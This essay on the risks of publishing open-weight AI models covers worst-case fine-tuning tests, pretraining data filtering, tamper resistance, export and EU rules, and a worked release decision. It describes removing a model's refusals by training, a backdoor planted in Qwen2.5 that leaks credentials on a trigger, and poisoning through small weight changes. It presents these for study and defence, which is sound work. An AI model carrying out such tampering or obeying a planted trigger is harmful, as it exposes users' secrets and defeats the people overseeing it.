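Technical ways of sharing only part of a model are less mature. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but this slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another method encrypts the model so that it accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that this method currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of a small modern coding model.

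A developer could also publish a different, smaller model. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes making large companies do this after a set delay. A small model would help researchers if findings about it carried over to the large one, but it wouldn't let anyone reproduce the large model's scores.

### Checking what an attacker could make of it

Attackers can alter published weights, so a developer needs to test altered copies of a model before releasing it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this.

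Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe that test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Working at OpenAI, they used the company's own training methods on gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version for biology, with practice in web research, and another for cybersecurity, with practice on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberate flaw to find a hidden piece of text.

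| Area | Compared with OpenAI's closed o3 model | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on the others | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four outside tests | About level on average | About 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Level or behind on every test | Not compared |

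No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the other open models the same extra training. But they acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that better ones might have improved performance. They also left out self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the High level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

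Both gaps matter more now that small groups can evolve a scaffold cheaply. An updated test would let a self-improvement loop tune the scaffold too, inside a strong sandbox. It would also need to compare against newer models, since o3 dates from 2025 and GLM-5.3's weights are already public.

Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of small advances can add up to a dangerous one. The remedy, as with an acceptance gate, is a fixed reference, here a danger level that doesn't change when competitors publish.

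A developer who runs such a test must still choose which alterations to try. *TamperBench* (2026) provides shared tools and uses them to test 21 open-weight models and variants against nine kinds of tampering. It describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers choose different attacks and measures. A claim that a model resists tampering therefore means little without a list of the attacks and how long each ran.

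### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They aimed to filter out biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge useful in making a weapon.

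The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues first flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. In the weaker version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those that seemed harmless. The stronger version removed every flagged document, or 8% to 10% of the total. The two-step filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

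The researchers then tried to teach the finished models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected only after training. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the protections added after training.

The cost of computing is only a modest obstacle to these attacks. Each took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data is harder to get, since the biology dataset they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Once someone shares a suitable dataset, that cost no longer protects a model.

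Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. A second defence blocked this, but it failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.
- Filtering works better on precise scientific knowledge than on tendencies such as producing abusive text.
- The details matter. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.
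- Offensive and defensive hacking draw on much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it is the one that concerns coding agents most.

It is also unclear how well data filtering works outside language models. Developers of biological models, which learn from protein or gene sequences, have left viral data out of training for safety. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover the missing capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the encouraging results from language models carry over, and measures how much computing it takes to restore what filtering removed.

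Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to retrain for harmful uses. Developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

It may help to start protecting a model during its main training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also pushed the model away from the unwanted subject, in this case medicine, at intervals throughout that training. To bring a model of one billion weights up to an ordinary model's performance, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but the model is small, and if getting past filtering alone costs an attacker $100, raising the cost to $2,000 might not stop them.

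A group that downloads its base model has these protections only if the original developer built them in. The group can't filter the data once the model has been trained on it, and fine-tuning can probably remove any protection the group adds later.

### What passes to the person who downloads a model

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for organizations that run open-weight models and may have to supply their own safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarizes it. An organization may receive a copy that someone has already altered. Even the open letter supporting open weights published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

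The guidance is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a file came from before testing how it acts. The publisher signs the file cryptographically, and the user checks that their copy matches the signed one. If there is no signature, the user should record the file's integrity as an open risk. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but not that the model was safe in the first place.

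Testing alone can't replace this check, because a hidden fault may appear only under conditions the tester doesn't think of. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery planted one in a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model leaked a project's credentials when given a particular trigger. In a separate study, changing about 0.02% of a model's weights was enough to plant a lasting fault. In a self-improving loop built on a tampered copy, every generation could inherit the fault.

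Some model files can run code when a program opens them, so a group should open an unfamiliar file in a sandbox or choose a format that stores only numbers. Repository scanners help, but researchers at F5 Labs warn that a clean scan doesn't guarantee that a file is safe.

Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that users protect an installed model with controls they can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, and that they watch for newly reported flaws and misuse. On December 1, Nvidia followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for measuring and reducing a model's risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a related public index tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't look safe just by refusing everything.

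A group that retrains a model also takes on the publisher's share of this work. The original signature no longer matches the new weights, so the loop should record a hash for every version it adopts, and the group should sign the version it publishes. The release notes should list the exact base model, the data used in each update, and the refusal rates before and after. Researchers are developing watermarks and statistical tests that can trace a model's ancestry from its weights, but a written record is simpler and more informative when the publisher is honest.

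### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules for open models. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements but still needs the copyright policy and the summary. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

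The exemption doesn't apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model, open or not, has to notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand that a provider withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, that could stop further official downloads but couldn't remove existing copies.

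Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into the original. This exempts nearly all small research projects, however much their changes affect safety.

The United States has no comparable federal rule for publishing weights. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it did not plan to publish. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. An opposing argument in Tech Policy Press is that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, although banning the models would be a terrible idea.

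State laws apply mainly to the largest developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report critical incidents to the state and publish a safety report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Because the thresholds depend on size, releasing a model's weights openly doesn't change whether these laws apply.

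US export controls treat publication more leniently than private sharing. They generally don't cover technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. A January 2025 rule on the weights of the most powerful models also excluded published weights, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Export controls can apply to private access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A university that plans to share unpublished weights with colleagues abroad should ask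 its export office first, even if it could later publish the same weights freely.

Restricting publication itself would be difficult. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check each user's identity, which would end open access and still do little about domestic misuse. Controls could still matter if a government applied them before a model was published.

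Using a Chinese base model may also become a legal problem. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", and describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting such models. A group that builds on Qwen should check the current rules just before release and keep its scaffold compatible with another model.

### A proposed trade: antitrust protection for open releases

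The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a bargain between the US government and the leading AI companies. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and the companies want a safe harbor that guarantees they won't be penalized for cooperating on security. In exchange, each company that uses it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had approved them.

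Each side has something the other wants. Just Security reports that company lawyers consider the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Developers outside those companies can't plan around American open models because releases are occasional and voluntary. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

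The proposal has some good features. Evaluation comes before publication, and a company that doesn't want to publish can decline the deal. It would also give users alternatives to models such as DeepSeek's, which did badly in CAISI's tests of resistance to malicious requests.

It would be hard to carry out, though. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the releases have to be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away companies' secrets, and that few models may meet all three conditions. GLM-5.3 reduces the number further, because an American model that beat it at coding might well have similar hacking skills, and an evaluator that took those skills seriously would have to reject the American model. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluator each time a release was due.

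Tying the two halves together also has drawbacks. If cooperation on security protects the public, a company that refuses to publish weights should arguably be able to cooperate too. Some people will also distrust any special legal protection for the largest companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others already see a risk of regulatory capture in the closed labs' calls for more scrutiny of open models.

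Other proposals address the issues separately. El Economista's *Anthropic responde a alianza para impulsar modelos de pesos abiertos* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before release, whether open or closed. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors keeping a mix of open and closed models and dropping export controls that don't work. Of these ideas, evaluation before release deals most directly with the fact that publication is permanent. Clearer antitrust guidance could go ahead without agreement on who should publish what.

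### One decision worked through

Suppose a university group has evolved a coding agent on an open-weight model, producing an improved scaffold and a retrained copy of the weights. The group has run the safety tests for each generation and now has to decide what to publish.

The group asks an outside evaluator to run 100 private hacking tasks in isolation. The evaluator first tests the best public combination of model and scaffold, then a worst-case version of the group's agent, with its refusals removed and its scaffold tuned for hacking tasks. The public system gets similar tuning to make the comparison fair, and it solves nine tasks. The table gives three hypothetical results for the group's agent, along with other findings that would support the same conclusions.

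| Finding | Favours full release | Favours staged access | Favours withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved, against 9 for the public system | 12 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Lead and its standard error, in percentage points | 3, with an error of about 4 | 11, with an error of about 5 | 22, with an error of about 5 |
| Inherited flaws | None found after a full check | A suspected flaw that the group is still investigating | A known flaw that the group can't remove |
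| Refusals | As strong as the base model's, or weaker with a clear warning | An unexplained loss | Little bearing, since an attacker can remove them anyway |
| Value to outsiders | They need the weights to check the result | They can check most of it through a hosted service | They can check the method without this agent |

With 12 tasks solved, the lead could easily be chance. The group should still withhold the weights if the public system is already close to a fixed danger level, but otherwise has little reason to. With 31 solved, the lead is unlikely to be chance, and publishing would give everyone a skill that no public system has.

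The middle result needs more evidence. The group could find out where the skill comes from by running the new scaffold with the original weights, and the new weights with an ordinary scaffold. If only the retrained weights raise the hacking score, the group can publish the scaffold and keep the weights on its own server. But if anyone could use the loop to repeat the retraining for a few hundred dollars, publishing the loop would give away most of what the group was trying to protect.

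The group might publish the paper now and offer a few outside researchers monitored accounts for three months, while the evaluator prepares 400 new tasks. If both systems solved the same shares of tasks as before, the lead would again be 11 points, but with a standard error of about 2.5. That result would justify withholding the agent until public systems caught up. If the lead shrank to two points and the researchers found no serious flaw, the group could publish everything.

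The legal check is short in this case. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. If the base model uses 3 billion weights at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. Retraining on a billion tokens adds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, or one part in 30,000. The group is far below the EU's one-third line and California's threshold, although it still has to follow the base model's licence, check for new sanctions, and clear any access for colleagues abroad with its export office.

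None of those rules would stop the group from publishing the version that solved 31 tasks, so someone at the university needs the authority to block its publication, preferably a person whose career doesn't depend on the paper. The group should give that person the evaluator's full report and set a date to review the decision, because a result that justifies withholding the weights in December may be out of date by summer.
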